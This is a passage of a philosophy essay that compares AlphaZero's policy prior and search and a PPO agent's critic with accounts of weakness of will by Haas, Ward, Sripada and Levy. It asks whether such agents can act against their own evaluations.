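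AlphaZero's policy head and search are something like Haas's habitual and deliberative systems. Haas's systems compete for control, but AlphaZero combines the policy head's prior with the search values and gives the prior less weight as the search grows. This resembles trusting deliberation more once it has more evidence, except that AlphaZero does not estimate how accurate either source is. A PPO agent has no counterpart to the competition between Haas's systems, because its critic can never select actions.

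*Weakness of Will*, a doctoral dissertation by Haas (2014), argues that interactions between such systems produce several kinds of weakness that feel the same to the person. One kind involves pruning. Early in deliberation, a strongly attractive option can cut off the branches that follow from its alternatives, and a strongly unattractive option can cut off its own branches. Haas applies this to J. L. Austin's case of a diner at a formal dinner who calmly takes two portions of an ice cream dessert. AlphaZero's prior can prune in much the same way, since the search may never try a move with a very low prior. But the program then has no search value for that move, so it is not acting against its evaluation. A similar question arises for Haas's account, because a diner who has stopped considering restraint may no longer judge it better.

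Zina Ward objects that explanations of this type apply to too many cases. Someone who means to drive to a friend's birthday party but absent-mindedly heads for work is controlled by habit but isn't weak-willed. The trained PPO agent is more like this driver than like the person who gets up to brush their teeth. Its critic could provide a better estimate of the alternatives, but the agent doesn't use the critic when choosing actions.

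Philosophers disagree about whether even people need a separate will to act against their own judgment. Chandra Sripada argues that they do, and that this will, which can also hold back desires, is what psychologists already study as cognitive control. In one of their tasks, people name the color of the ink a word is printed in while ignoring the word itself. An unconscious weighing of pros and cons helps determine whether a person makes this kind of effort, and its result can differ from that of conscious deliberation.

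None of the four designs has a component that decides whether to restrain the agent's policy. AlphaZero's search can lead to a different move from the one its policy head favors, but engineers set the strength of the prior and the length of the search. An agent would match Sripada's account more closely if it learned when to suppress its usual action and sometimes failed to do so even when it estimated that another action was better.

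Levy doubts that people ever act against a judgment they are making at that moment. A cue such as the sight of a drink may change the judgment just before the act, and people have too little access to their own minds to notice. This doubt does not apply to AlphaZero, because an engineer can record the search values and visit counts at the moment the program moves. It remains an open question whether a search value is enough like a judgment that acting against it would count as weakness of will.
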